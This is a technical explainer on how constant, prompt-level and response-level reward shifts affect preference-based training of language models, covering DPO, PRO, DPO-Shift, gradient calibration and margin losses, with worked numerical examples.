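# Reward shifts and reference points in preference-based training of language models

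## Implicit rewards and three ways to shift them

Preference-based training is a late stage of building a language model, in which developers adjust the model using people's judgements of its answers. By then the model has learned to predict text and has usually been trained to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). For most judgements, a rater compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. This is easier than giving marks out of ten, but it doesn't show whether either response was good. Many training methods nevertheless use scores with a zero point, which they set in different places. The placement determines what the model learns under some methods and makes no difference under others.

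A policy π is a language model viewed as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. A preference dataset is a collection of triples (x, y_w, y_l), each made up of a prompt, the response that won the comparison and the response that lost. For example, suppose a prompt asks how long cooked rice keeps and has only two possible responses. Response A is "Four days." Response B is "Four days in the fridge, if you cooled it quickly." Raters prefer B two times out of three.

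### From comparisons to a reward

The usual statistical account of such data is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and that raters choose between two responses with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and the larger the gap, the more often the higher-reward response wins. For the rice prompt, a win rate of two thirds means a gap of log 2, about 0.69. Rewards of 1.00 for A and 1.69 for B fit the raters' choices perfectly, and so do −40 and −39.31. A reward model is a network that learns r by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that its zero is arbitrary for each prompt separately, and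 that the model of choice behind it is a convenient likelihood and does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then change the policy so that it earns more of this reward. Left to itself, that would concentrate the policy on whatever response scores highest, including responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. So the objective charges for movement away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model:

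J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the KL divergence, which measures how far p is from q. It is never negative, is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and generally changes if p and q are swapped. The positive coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from π_ref. In the example, π_ref gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, and β is 0.5.

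The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Z(x), the partition function, is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through it line by line. Take the logarithm of the formula for π\*, solve it for r, and put the result back into J. Everything collapses to

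J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) notes in its version of the argument that the term β log Z(x) does not depend on π. The best policy is therefore the one that makes the remaining divergence zero, and only π\* does this. The argument requires Z(x) to be finite and π_ref to give nonzero probability to every response the policy might use.

For the rice prompt, exp(r/β) is 7.39 for A and 29.56 for B, four times as much. The reference policy favours A by four to one, so the two factors cancel and π\* gives each response a probability of one half. Z is 11.82. J is 1.14 for the reference policy, 0.89 for always answering B, because the penalty exceeds the gain in reward, and 1.24 for π\*.

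### The implicit reward

Solving the formula for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The reward is therefore readable from the policy that it produced, apart from an unknown amount that is the same for every response to the prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training method. They took the readable part as a reward in its own right,

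r̂_θ(x, y) = β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

for a policy π_θ still in training, and fitted it to the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model (their loss, DPO, compares the implicit rewards of the two responses in a pair). The quantity r̂_θ is the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made likelier than they were under the reference policy and negative for those it has made less likely. At π\* the implicit reward of A is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.8) = −0.235 and that of B is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.2) = 0.458. The gap is still 0.69. Both numbers are the original rewards minus β log Z, which is 1.235.

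The value 1.235 is β log Z(x), the reward at which the implicit reward is zero. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from the reference policy, and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) identifies it as the moment generating function of the reference policy's rewards, evaluated at 1/β. For a given β, it depends only on how often the reference policy earns each level of reward. The value of β log Z(x) therefore lies between the reference policy's average reward (1.14 here) and the highest available reward (1.69). It approaches the average as β grows and the maximum as β nears zero. At the optimum, a response has a positive implicit reward only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is somewhat higher than the reference policy's average. Computing this threshold for a real model would require summing over every possible response, and no formula for it is available without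 some restriction on how the rewards are distributed.

The inversion works for any policy, well trained or not. With r̂_θ as the reward, the policy that maximises J is π_θ itself. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that this correspondence holds at each fixed θ. The implicit reward changes as training changes the policy, so training does not maximise one fixed score. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes the log-ratio between a teacher model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it, and trains a different model with this log-ratio as the reward. It treats the log-ratio as the teacher's reward up to a positive scale and a constant per prompt, which assumes that the teacher reached the optimum of some KL-penalised objective.

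### A constant, a prompt term and a response term

A reward shift is a term added to or subtracted from the reward. It can be a constant c, which is the same for every prompt and response; a prompt term h(x), which is the same for all responses to a prompt but may differ between prompts; or a response term, which differs between responses to the same prompt.

Adding a constant c to the reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z(x) by exp(c/β), so the factor cancels and π\* does not change. The same holds for a shift h(x), because the sum in Z(x) runs over responses to a single prompt. Such a shift adds h(x) to the reward for every response to x, so it changes the objective J by the same amount for every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. This result is slightly stronger because it also covers a real network that cannot represent π\* exactly.

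Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards produce the same Bradley–Terry probabilities and the same optimal policy, so we cannot distinguish them using the raters' choices or the objective. Choosing one reward from an equivalence class is a matter of convention. Researchers who infer rewards from observed behaviour must also make this choice, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes several conventions: fix the reward of one chosen action, make the rewards sum to zero, or fix their average under a reference policy. The numbers below are the rewards for the rice prompt under these conventions, along with the implicit reward.

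| Convention | Reward of A | Reward of B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards as first written down | 1.000 | 1.693 | 0.693 |
| A fixed at zero | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Rewards sum to zero | −0.347 | 0.347 | 0.693 |
| Average of zero under π_ref | −0.139 | 0.555 | 0.693 |
| Implicit reward at π\* | −0.235 | 0.458 | 0.693 |

Rewards can be shifted in more ways when they are assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word) than when they are assigned only to the whole response. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses a wider notion of equivalence for token-level rewards, under which the reward at each step may gain Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), where a state is the text so far and Φ is any function of it. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel. If Φ is zero once the response has ended, the rewards for individual tokens can change considerably while their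 total changes only by −Φ(prompt), which does not affect the optimum.

A response term is another matter. The important case is β log π_ref(y|x), because the KL penalty already contains it. Written out, the objective is

J(π) = E_{y∼π}[r(x, y) + β log π_ref(y|x)] + β H(π),

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out it is. Subtract β log π_ref from the reward and the reference policy drops out altogether. What is left is E[r] + β H(π), and its optimum is proportional to exp(r/β), exactly as if π_ref had been uniform. For the rice prompt the optimum moves from one half each to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The comparisons notice as well. The gap between the shifted rewards is 1.39, so the Bradley–Terry model now predicts that raters choose B four times in five, where they in fact choose it two times in three.

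*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference policy as a prior over texts and exp(r/β) as evidence. A uniform reference is then a flat prior, which gives a fluent answer and a random string of the same length equal probability, so only the reward can separate them. Reward models learn from comparisons between mostly fluent texts, so they get little training in making this distinction. In addition, if responses can be arbitrarily long and rewards have a lower bound, the sum of exp(r/β) over all responses is infinite, and the optimum exists only under a length limit.

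### Why implicit rewards cannot all rise

An ordinary reward model can add ten to every score. A policy cannot do that to its implicit rewards. Since exp(r̂_θ/β) is just π_θ/π_ref,

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂_θ(x, y)/β) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) = 1

for every prompt. The equation holds at every step of training, for good policies and bad ones, as long as π_ref gives some probability to every response. If all the implicit rewards were above zero, the sum on the left would exceed one. So whenever some go up from a given starting point, others must come down. For the rice prompt at π\*, the sum is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The same equation picks a single member out of each equivalence class, because adding h(x) would multiply the sum by exp(h(x)/β), which equals one only when h(x) is zero.

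The limit applies to all possible responses taken together. A training set contains only about two of the astronomically many possible responses to each prompt, so a policy can raise the probability of both at the expense of responses that no rater has seen, or lower both. Neither can happen in an example with only two possible responses, because raising the probability of one lowers the other's.

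Averages of the implicit reward obey a stricter rule. Average it over responses drawn from the reference policy:

E_{y∼π_ref}[β log(π_θ/π_ref)] = −β KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

Average it over responses from the trained policy:

E_{y∼π_θ}[β log(π_θ/π_ref)] = +β KL(π_θ‖π_ref).

Both lines follow from the definition of the KL divergence, which is never negative. The average implicit reward is therefore at most zero under the reference policy and at least zero under the trained policy. At π\* in the example, the averages are −0.096 and +0.112. Their sizes differ because the divergence is not symmetric. Their signs differ because the trained policy more often produces responses whose probability training has raised, while the reference policy still produces those whose probability training has lowered. Two engineers who log "mean implicit reward" for the same model can see one curve fall and the other rise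 if one uses old samples from the reference policy and the other uses fresh samples from the trained policy.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues used the first identity to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses, which had puzzled people who train with it. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on summaries of Reddit posts. When SFT came first, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected responses both declined, although the gap between them widened. Without SFT, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and that of the preferred responses stayed above zero. They argue that developers commonly do SFT on the preferred responses, so the reference policy resembles the source of those responses, and the average implicit reward over that source has to fall. This argument is convincing for the average under π_ref. Extending it to the preferred responses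 in the dataset requires the SFT model to match their distribution closely. Real models match it only roughly, so the identity makes a fall likely for those responses but doesn't guarantee it.

### Optimum, gradient and the two families of loss

A shift that leaves the optimum unchanged can still affect training. Suppose one parameter, the log-odds of B, controls the policy for the rice prompt, and training starts from π_ref. The basic policy-gradient method samples a response and multiplies its reward by the derivative of its log-probability, which is −0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With rewards of 1.00 and 1.69, the gradient estimate is −0.20 after sampling A and 1.35 after sampling B, and the average over many samples is 0.11. (The KL penalty adds nothing at the start, when the policy equals π_ref.) Adding ten to both rewards changes the two estimates to −2.20 and 9.35. Their average is still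 0.11, but their standard deviation rises from 0.62 to 4.6. Rafailov and colleagues note more generally that leaving out the term β log Z does not change the optimal policy but can make the gradient so noisy that learning becomes unstable.

For losses fitted to a fixed dataset, what matters most is whether the loss scores responses in pairs or singly. A pairwise loss, such as −log σ(r(B) − r(A)), depends only on the difference between two rewards. For the rice prompt, with B as the winner, the loss is 0.41 with the original rewards and with every other row of the table. Its gradient with respect to the two scores is also the same for every row, pushing B up and A down with a magnitude of one third each.

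A pointwise loss scores each response separately, as with a thumbs-up for B and a thumbs-down for A: −log σ(r(B)) − log σ(−r(A)). In this loss, zero is a threshold. If A has a reward of 1.00 and B has 1.69, the loss is 1.48. The gradient pushes A down with a force of 0.73 and B up with only 0.16, because B is already well above zero and A is above zero when it should be below. Subtracting 1.235 from both rewards gives the implicit rewards, for which the loss is 1.07 and the forces are 0.44 on A and 0.39 on B. The ranking of the responses and the gap between them are the same in both cases. The level that such a loss treats as zero is its reference point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) took this term from prospect theory, the psychology of how people perceive gains and losses.

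Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether this distinction matters in practice. They put four pairwise and four pointwise methods through the same two-stage training, tuned each one separately, and had a stronger model judge the results. With Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons and the pointwise methods between 13.5% and 17.3%. Every pairwise method had a higher win rate than every pointwise one, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the type of method made no difference. With a 3B model the results were mixed, and on an easier summarisation task nearly all the methods won more than 90% of the time.

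Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the prompt term. A pairwise loss has no gradient in the direction that moves both scores for a prompt together, whereas a pointwise loss generally does. They suggest that pointwise training uses part of a model's capacity to correct each prompt's average score, which on tasks of medium difficulty leaves too little for the pairs the model still ranks wrongly. They support this with small controlled experiments and an analysis of real data, but it remains a hypothesis, and they leave open whether removing this prompt-level bias is ever worthwhile. The eight methods also differ in ways other than their treatment of zero, so the size of the gap on ArenaHard does not measure the effect of a reward shift alone.

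## DPO: a shift that cancels within each pair

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) can fit the implicit reward to comparisons because the partition function Z(x) cancels when the loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Every other term that depends only on the prompt cancels too. The drawback is that DPO controls only the difference between the two implicit rewards, not their absolute values, and in practice training often makes both responses less likely.

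### Deriving the loss

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of the winner y_w and the loser y_l. Writing each reward in terms of the optimal policy π\* and subtracting gives

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

= [β log(π\*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) + β log Z(x)] − [β log(π\*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) + β log Z(x)]

= β log(π\*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π\*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

Z(x) is the same number in both brackets, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π\*. The two remaining terms become the implicit rewards of the winner and the loser, r̂_w and r̂_l for short, and they go into the same loss that trains a reward model:

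L = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l).

Training minimises the average of L over the dataset. Adding a constant, or a term h(x) that depends only on the prompt, to the reward does not change the loss, because (r̂_w + h(x)) − (r̂_l + h(x)) = r̂_w − r̂_l. If the added term differs between the two responses, the difference does not cancel, so margins and changes of reference policy alter the loss.

Wang (2025), in *ADPO*, extends the cancellation from pairs to rankings of several responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best remaining response. The probability of each choice is proportional to exp(reward), so a term that depends only on the prompt multiplies every candidate's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized.

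For the gradient, note that the derivative of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −σ(−d), and that π_ref is fixed, so the gradient of an implicit reward is β∇log π_θ. Together these give

∇L = −β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) [∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x)].

A training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, and the weight σ(r̂_l − r̂_w) scales the step. The weight is one half at the start, when the policy equals π_ref and both implicit rewards are zero. It falls to 0.27 when the winner's implicit reward is higher by 1 and to 0.02 when it is higher by 4, and it is 0.98 when the loser's is higher by 4. A term that depends only on the prompt cancels inside the weight, as it does in the loss, and does not appear in the bracket. DPO therefore takes exactly the same training steps with a shifted reward as without the shift. Because the term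 cancels, DPO also avoids the extra noise that a shift adds to a policy-gradient method.

### One gap, many policies

To see how much the gap leaves undetermined, suppose that the prompt about cooked rice has other responses besides A and B. The reference policy assigns these other responses half of its probability and still makes A four times as likely as B, and β is still 0.5. The table compares two trained policies, one that keeps B likely and one that does not.

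| | A | B | All others | r̂ of A | r̂ of B | Loss when B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.693 |
| High policy | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.405 |
| Low policy | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.992 | −2.303 | −1.609 | 0.405 |

The high policy gives the preferred response B a hundred times the probability that the low policy does, but the two have the same gap, the same loss and the same gradient weight of one third. Raters prefer B two times out of three, so the average loss over many ratings is smallest at a gap of log 2, or 0.693. Both policies have this gap and so minimise the average loss exactly, even though the low policy almost never gives either of the responses that raters saw.

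Comparisons with all the other responses to a prompt would determine the policy's probabilities for that prompt. They would fix the gaps between all the implicit rewards, and only one policy has a given set of gaps, because probabilities add up to one. A dataset with one pair per prompt lacks these comparisons, so policies that assign different probabilities to the pair can fit it equally well. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) call this likelihood underdetermination in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*.

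When a dataset has one pair per prompt, it usually records a single verdict on that pair. If the only verdict is that B beat A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their implicit rewards grows, so it has no minimum. A policy can keep widening the gap by making A less likely, whether B becomes more or less likely.

### How both probabilities fall

This freedom permits a fall but doesn't explain one. Rafailov and colleagues offered a reason to expect it when supervised fine-tuning comes first. Another reason lies in the geometry of a single training step, which Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After a small step on one pair, and leaving out a positive factor common to both,

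- log π_θ(y_w|x) changes by ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l;
- log π_θ(y_l|x) changes by g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖².

The difference between the two changes is ‖g_w − g_l‖², which is never negative, so the step widens the gap or leaves it unchanged. The winner's probability still falls whenever g_w·g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², which happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the loser's is longer. Then lowering the loser's probability lowers the winner's by more than the winner's own term raises it. For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the winner's log-probability changes by −1 and the loser's by −3, so the gap grows by 2 while both responses become less likely.

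The two responses in a pair often have similar gradients because their texts are similar. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured g_w·g_l for a Llama 3 8B model after SFT, using test pairs from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of answers from several models, scored by GPT-4. The product was positive for 71.4% of the pairs. In one pair they quote, the chosen and rejected answers are both the single word "Female." The winner's probability falls only if the product is also larger than ‖g_w‖².

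Jian and colleagues tracked these terms during DPO training of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, as ‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l went from positive to negative. The rejected response's log-probability fell throughout.

They also examined which responses gain probability during DPO training. They asked the same model for 11 × 12, sampled 500 answers, and trained on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving the model's most common answer out of both sets. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted answer also became more likely. This was one prompt and one small model, so it shows only that DPO training can make unrated responses more likely.

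### Adding the missing comparisons

Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), the method of Guo and colleagues, starts by splitting the DPO loss in two. For a single comparison with gap d = r̂_w − r̂_l, the split is an identity:

−log σ(d) = −d/2 + KL(½‖σ(d)) + log 2.

Here KL(½‖q) is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability q. The term −d/2 pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down with constant force. The KL term pulls the gap d back towards zero and has the same value whichever response won. Averaged over all pairs of responses, the −d/2 term becomes −β E[s(y) log π_θ(y|x)], where s(y) is the average rate at which y beats other responses, minus one half.

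The KL term doesn't require ratings, so it can include responses that no rater has seen. Ordinary DPO evaluates it only on the rated pair, and Guo and colleagues argue that this shortcut leaves the reward level undetermined. They prove that if the term covers every possible response and a best policy exists, that policy gives every unrated response the same multiple, C, of its reference probability. Responses with positive scores get more than C times their reference probability, and those with negative scores get less.

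Nobody can sum over every possible response, so PRO lumps all the unrated ones into a single "hyper response" H. Its probability is whatever the rated pair leaves over, 1 − π_θ(y_w|x) − π_θ(y_l|x), and its implicit reward r̂_H follows from that. The rated responses end up with the same probabilities as they would under the full sum, although the loss no longer controls how probability is spread within H. For pairs, one version of PRO is

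L = −log σ(r̂_w − r̂_l) + F(r̂_w − r̂_H) + F(r̂_l − r̂_H), with F(t) = −½ log σ(t) − ½ log σ(−t).

The two extra terms are what DPO would compute if raters had also compared each response with H and split evenly. For the rice prompt, the loss is 1.98 for the high policy and 2.91 for the low one, which breaks the tie in favour of the policy that keeps B likely.

Real responses are so long that each has a tiny probability, and H holds nearly all the rest. The implicit reward of H is therefore almost exactly zero, and Guo and colleagues set it to zero in all their experiments. The extra terms then pull each response's implicit reward towards zero, so the reference policy's probability for a response becomes a reference point. With a single recorded verdict, and rewards free to take any value, this loss is smallest at r̂_w = 0.76 and r̂_l = −0.76, a gap of about 1.5. Widening the gap further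 would raise this loss, whereas it would continue to lower the DPO loss.

Guo and colleagues first trained Pythia 6.9B with β at 0.1 on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of about 170,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Under DPO, responses grew much longer during training and won fewer comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses, with another model as judge. Under PRO, length and win rate stayed close to their early values. KTO, a pointwise method, has a zero in its loss, but the average length of its responses still grew from 113.6 to 235.6. Guo and colleagues suspect that KTO's gradient vanishes for responses whose implicit reward has fallen too far. If they are right, a fixed zero does not help when the loss is nearly flat far from it.

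They then trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, tuning β separately for each method. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, PRO scored 6.06 and DPO 5.52. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.02 and DPO 19.22. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares answers with those of a fixed model, PRO's win rate was 20.21% and DPO's 18.36% after a correction for length. Without the correction, DPO was slightly ahead, 19.80% to 19.56%. The preferred responses' implicit rewards stayed above zero under PRO, while under DPO they rose at first and then fell steadily.

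The weight on the KL term, α, can greatly affect the win rate. Guo and colleagues applied a version of PRO for single ratings to Anthropic-HH after discarding 99% of the positive examples. The win rate was 5.57% with α at 2.5 and 57.21% with α at 17.5. On the full data, it was 53.37%.

PRO gives up the size of the reward gap but can keep the ordering, since the optimal rewards for a single pair still rank the preferred response higher. A real model shares its parameters across many pairs, however, and a weaker training signal on the hard ones could leave more of them in the wrong order. Guo and colleagues do not report preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, so the size of this effect is unknown.

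### Scaling down the rejected reward

DPO-Shift makes a smaller change to the loss. It multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number λ between zero and one:

L = −log σ(r̂_w − λ r̂_l).

Adding c to both rewards now gives (r̂_w + c) − λ(r̂_l + c) = r̂_w − λ r̂_l + (1 − λ)c, so the shift changes the loss argument by (1 − λ)c. In the rice example, the low policy's rewards are each 2.303 below the high policy's, so with λ at 0.9 its loss argument is 0.23 lower. The low policy's loss is 0.49 and the high policy's is 0.41, so this loss favors the high policy much less strongly than PRO does.

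The partition function no longer cancels either, so starting from the full reward would leave (1 − λ)β log Z(x) inside the loss. Yang and colleagues drop this term without comment. In effect, they make the reward zero when the policy gives a response the same probability as π_ref does, as in PRO's experiments.

λ scales down the rejected response's gradient, so the update direction is g_w − λg_l instead of DPO's g_w − g_l. Compared with DPO, and again up to a positive factor, one step adds (1 − λ) g_w·g_l to the change in the winner's log-probability and (1 − λ)(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²) to the growth of the gap. This is exact for the first small step, when both methods have a weight of one half, but the weights differ later. On the UltraFeedback test pairs, g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4%, as above, and g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖² was negative for 81.7%. On most pairs, then, DPO-Shift gives the winner a higher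 log-probability than DPO does and makes the gap grow more slowly.

In the pair whose two answers are both "Female.", g_w and g_l are equal, so DPO has no gradient. DPO-Shift has a gradient proportional to (1 − λ)g_w, which makes the answer more likely. DPO-Shift therefore partly trains the model to imitate text that the two responses share.

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with values of λ from 0.5 to 0.95. Lower values made the preferred responses more likely but reduced preference accuracy. At 0.9 and 0.95, accuracy on the Llama model was almost the same as under DPO. Even so, λ = 0.95 made the preferred responses much more likely than DPO did. Perplexity on the preferred test responses, which is the inverse of the typical probability per token, was 4.5 after DPO-Shift and 19.0 after DPO. These values correspond to probabilities of about 0.22 and 0.05 per token.

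The benefit for answer quality is less clear. On MT-Bench, the Llama model scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.12 with λ at 0.5, 6.74 at 0.9 and 6.44 at 0.95. The Qwen model scored 6.88 after DPO. No fixed λ scored higher, but raising λ gradually from 0.95 to 1 during training gave 7.04. Changes this small and irregular may be partly noise. DPO-Shift did better than DPO in direct comparisons when λ was near one, but the judge's prompt included the dataset's answer and instructions to favour responses close to it in meaning. This test favours DPO-Shift because the method raises the probability of the dataset's answers.

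In one run with λ = 1.05, the Llama model soon produced unreadable text. This may have happened because 1 − λ is negative when λ is above one, so lowering both rewards together reduces the loss, and log-probabilities have no lower limit.

### Rebalancing the two gradients

A third repair changes the update but not the loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, observe that for any loss built from the two log-probabilities, the training step has the form d_w g_w − d_l g_l, and the choice of loss affects only the coefficients d_w and d_l. In DPO both coefficients equal β σ(r̂_l − r̂_w), while in DPO-Shift the ratio d_w/d_l is 1/λ.

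Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between g_w and g_l, and suppose that it is positive. A small step then lowers the rejected response, or leaves it level, without lowering the preferred one exactly when

ρ ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖.

Chen and colleagues call this range the disentanglement band. Below it, both responses become less likely, and above it, both become more likely. As ρ approaches one, the band shrinks to a point, so it is very hard to make one of two nearly identical responses less likely without doing the same to the other.

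Their method, reward calibration, targets the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale, where d_w/d_l = ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖. It multiplies the winner's gradient by a factor and divides the loser's by the same factor, without changing the value of the loss. The high and low policies for the rice prompt therefore still have the same loss. Reward calibration changes the path training takes from the reference policy, but it doesn't give the loss a zero point.

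For the earlier gradients, g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the band runs from 2 to 2.5, and DPO's ratio of 1 lies below it. Calibration raises the ratio to 2.24. The winner's log-probability then rises by 0.16 and the loser's falls by 0.35, whereas under DPO they fall by 1 and 3. The gap grows by 0.51 per step, about a quarter as much as under DPO.

To limit the extra computation, Chen and colleagues estimate the gradient lengths from the model's last trainable layers and smooth them over many steps. Training Mistral 7B with DPO took about 11¼ hours with calibration and just under 11 without. In most of their runs, the likelihood of the preferred response stayed level for longer while that of the rejected one fell, often after a short early stage in which both moved together.

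The headline gain from calibration is large mainly because the plain DPO run had collapsed. After one pass through UltraFeedback, Mistral 7B averaged 24.26 on six benchmarks with plain DPO and 36.44 with calibration. The plain run scored 22.70 on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, which is about what guessing would score. After a second pass, the averages were nearly equal, at 36.84 with plain DPO and 36.93 with calibration. Gains on other models were modest, from 44.80 to 45.28 on Qwen2.5 7B and from 26.91 to 28.77 on Pythia 2.8B, which Chen and colleagues tested on four of the benchmarks.

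They report no preference accuracy, and say only that the gap kept growing steadily, at a rate that could differ from the uncalibrated run's. The worked example suggests that slower growth of the gap might reduce accuracy. A pair that starts in the wrong order would need more steps to reach the right one, and a run of fixed length may end first.

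## A margin between the preferred and the rejected response

An amount added to both rewards in a pair cancels in the DPO loss, but an amount added to only one of them does not. Several methods use this to make the winner lead by a margin Δ, with the loss

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l − Δ).

Subtracting Δ from the preferred response's reward has the same effect as adding it to the rejected response's reward. If it is subtracted, a response's reward is lowered when the response is preferred and unchanged when it is rejected, so no fixed change to that reward has the same effect. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, note that such a term is called the home advantage in the statistics of paired comparisons. In a football league, the fixture list decides which team is at home before the match, whereas here the advantage always goes to the response that lost.

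Write d for the gap r_w − r_l. The gradient is

∇L = −σ(Δ − d) ∇d.

With implicit rewards, ∇d is the same as in DPO, so the margin changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. A small step that would lower both probabilities under DPO therefore still lowers both. With Δ = 1, the weight σ(Δ − d) starts at 0.73 instead of DPO's 0.50, and it falls to 0.50 only when d reaches 1.

### Labels that never conflict

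If raters always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss has no finite optimum for the margin Δ to shift, so Δ affects only how long the pair's gradient stays large. If the gap grows at a rate proportional to the weight, the time to go from zero to D is proportional to D + e^(−Δ)(e^D − 1). Reaching a gap of 4 takes 57.6 units of time without a margin and 23.7 with Δ = 1. Since training runs for a fixed number of steps, a margin produces a wider final gap in practice. Pairs also share the model's parameters, so a margin that varies between pairs changes which of them influence the model most.

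*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the gradient for SimPO, a method with a fixed margin, and says it pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart until the gap between them reaches the margin. But the gradient's weight is still one half at that point, the same as at the start of DPO, and it then declines towards zero without reaching it. The paper argues that this pressure makes models more confident whether or not the preferred answer is true. This is right about the loss, which doesn't depend on truth, but it also applies to DPO without a margin.

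Stopping the push for a wider margin altogether requires a different loss. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) multiplies a sigmoid by max(0, m − d), where d is the gap in average log-probability per token, so the gradient of this term is zero once d reaches m = 1.5. Without this hard limit, Gemma 3 4B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.15 to 5.90 and its ArenaHard score from 13.1 to 12.4, though the second drop is within the reported error.

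### Labels that conflict

When raters disagree about a pair, each response is sometimes the winner, and the margin counts against both. Let p be the share of raters who prefer the first response, and let d now be its reward minus the other's. The average loss is

−p log σ(d − Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−d − Δ),

and setting its derivative to zero gives

p σ(Δ − d) = (1 − p) σ(Δ + d).

With p = 0.75 and no margin, the optimal gap is d = log 3, or about 1.10. With a margin of Δ = 1, it is about 1.78. The table gives the gap for other cases.

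| Share preferring the first response | Δ = −1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 67% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 1.20 | 2.03 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 1.10 | 1.78 | 2.71 |
| 95% | 2.17 | 2.94 | 3.90 | 4.89 |

A margin has no effect on an evenly split pair, and it adds nearly its full size when almost all raters agree. For the rice prompt (the 67% row), a margin of 1 raises the optimal policy's probability for B from 0.50 to 0.73. DPO would reach the same probability without a margin if β were 0.29 instead of 0.5. For the 75% pair, the equivalent β is 0.31, so no single change to β reproduces the margin's effect on every pair.

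*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) includes a derivation that helps explain why the optimum moves. It adds Gumbel noise to each reward and shows that the first response then leads by more than Δ with probability σ(d − Δ). By the same argument, the second leads by more than Δ with probability σ(−d − Δ). For a positive margin, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability of a near tie, in which neither response leads by more than Δ. At a gap of 1.78 with Δ = 1, that probability is about a quarter. A dataset of wins and losses contains no ties, so minimising the loss widens the gap to make near ties rarer. The fitted rewards then no longer match the raters under the Bradley–Terry model. A gap of 1.78 implies that 86% of raters prefer the first response, but only 75% do.

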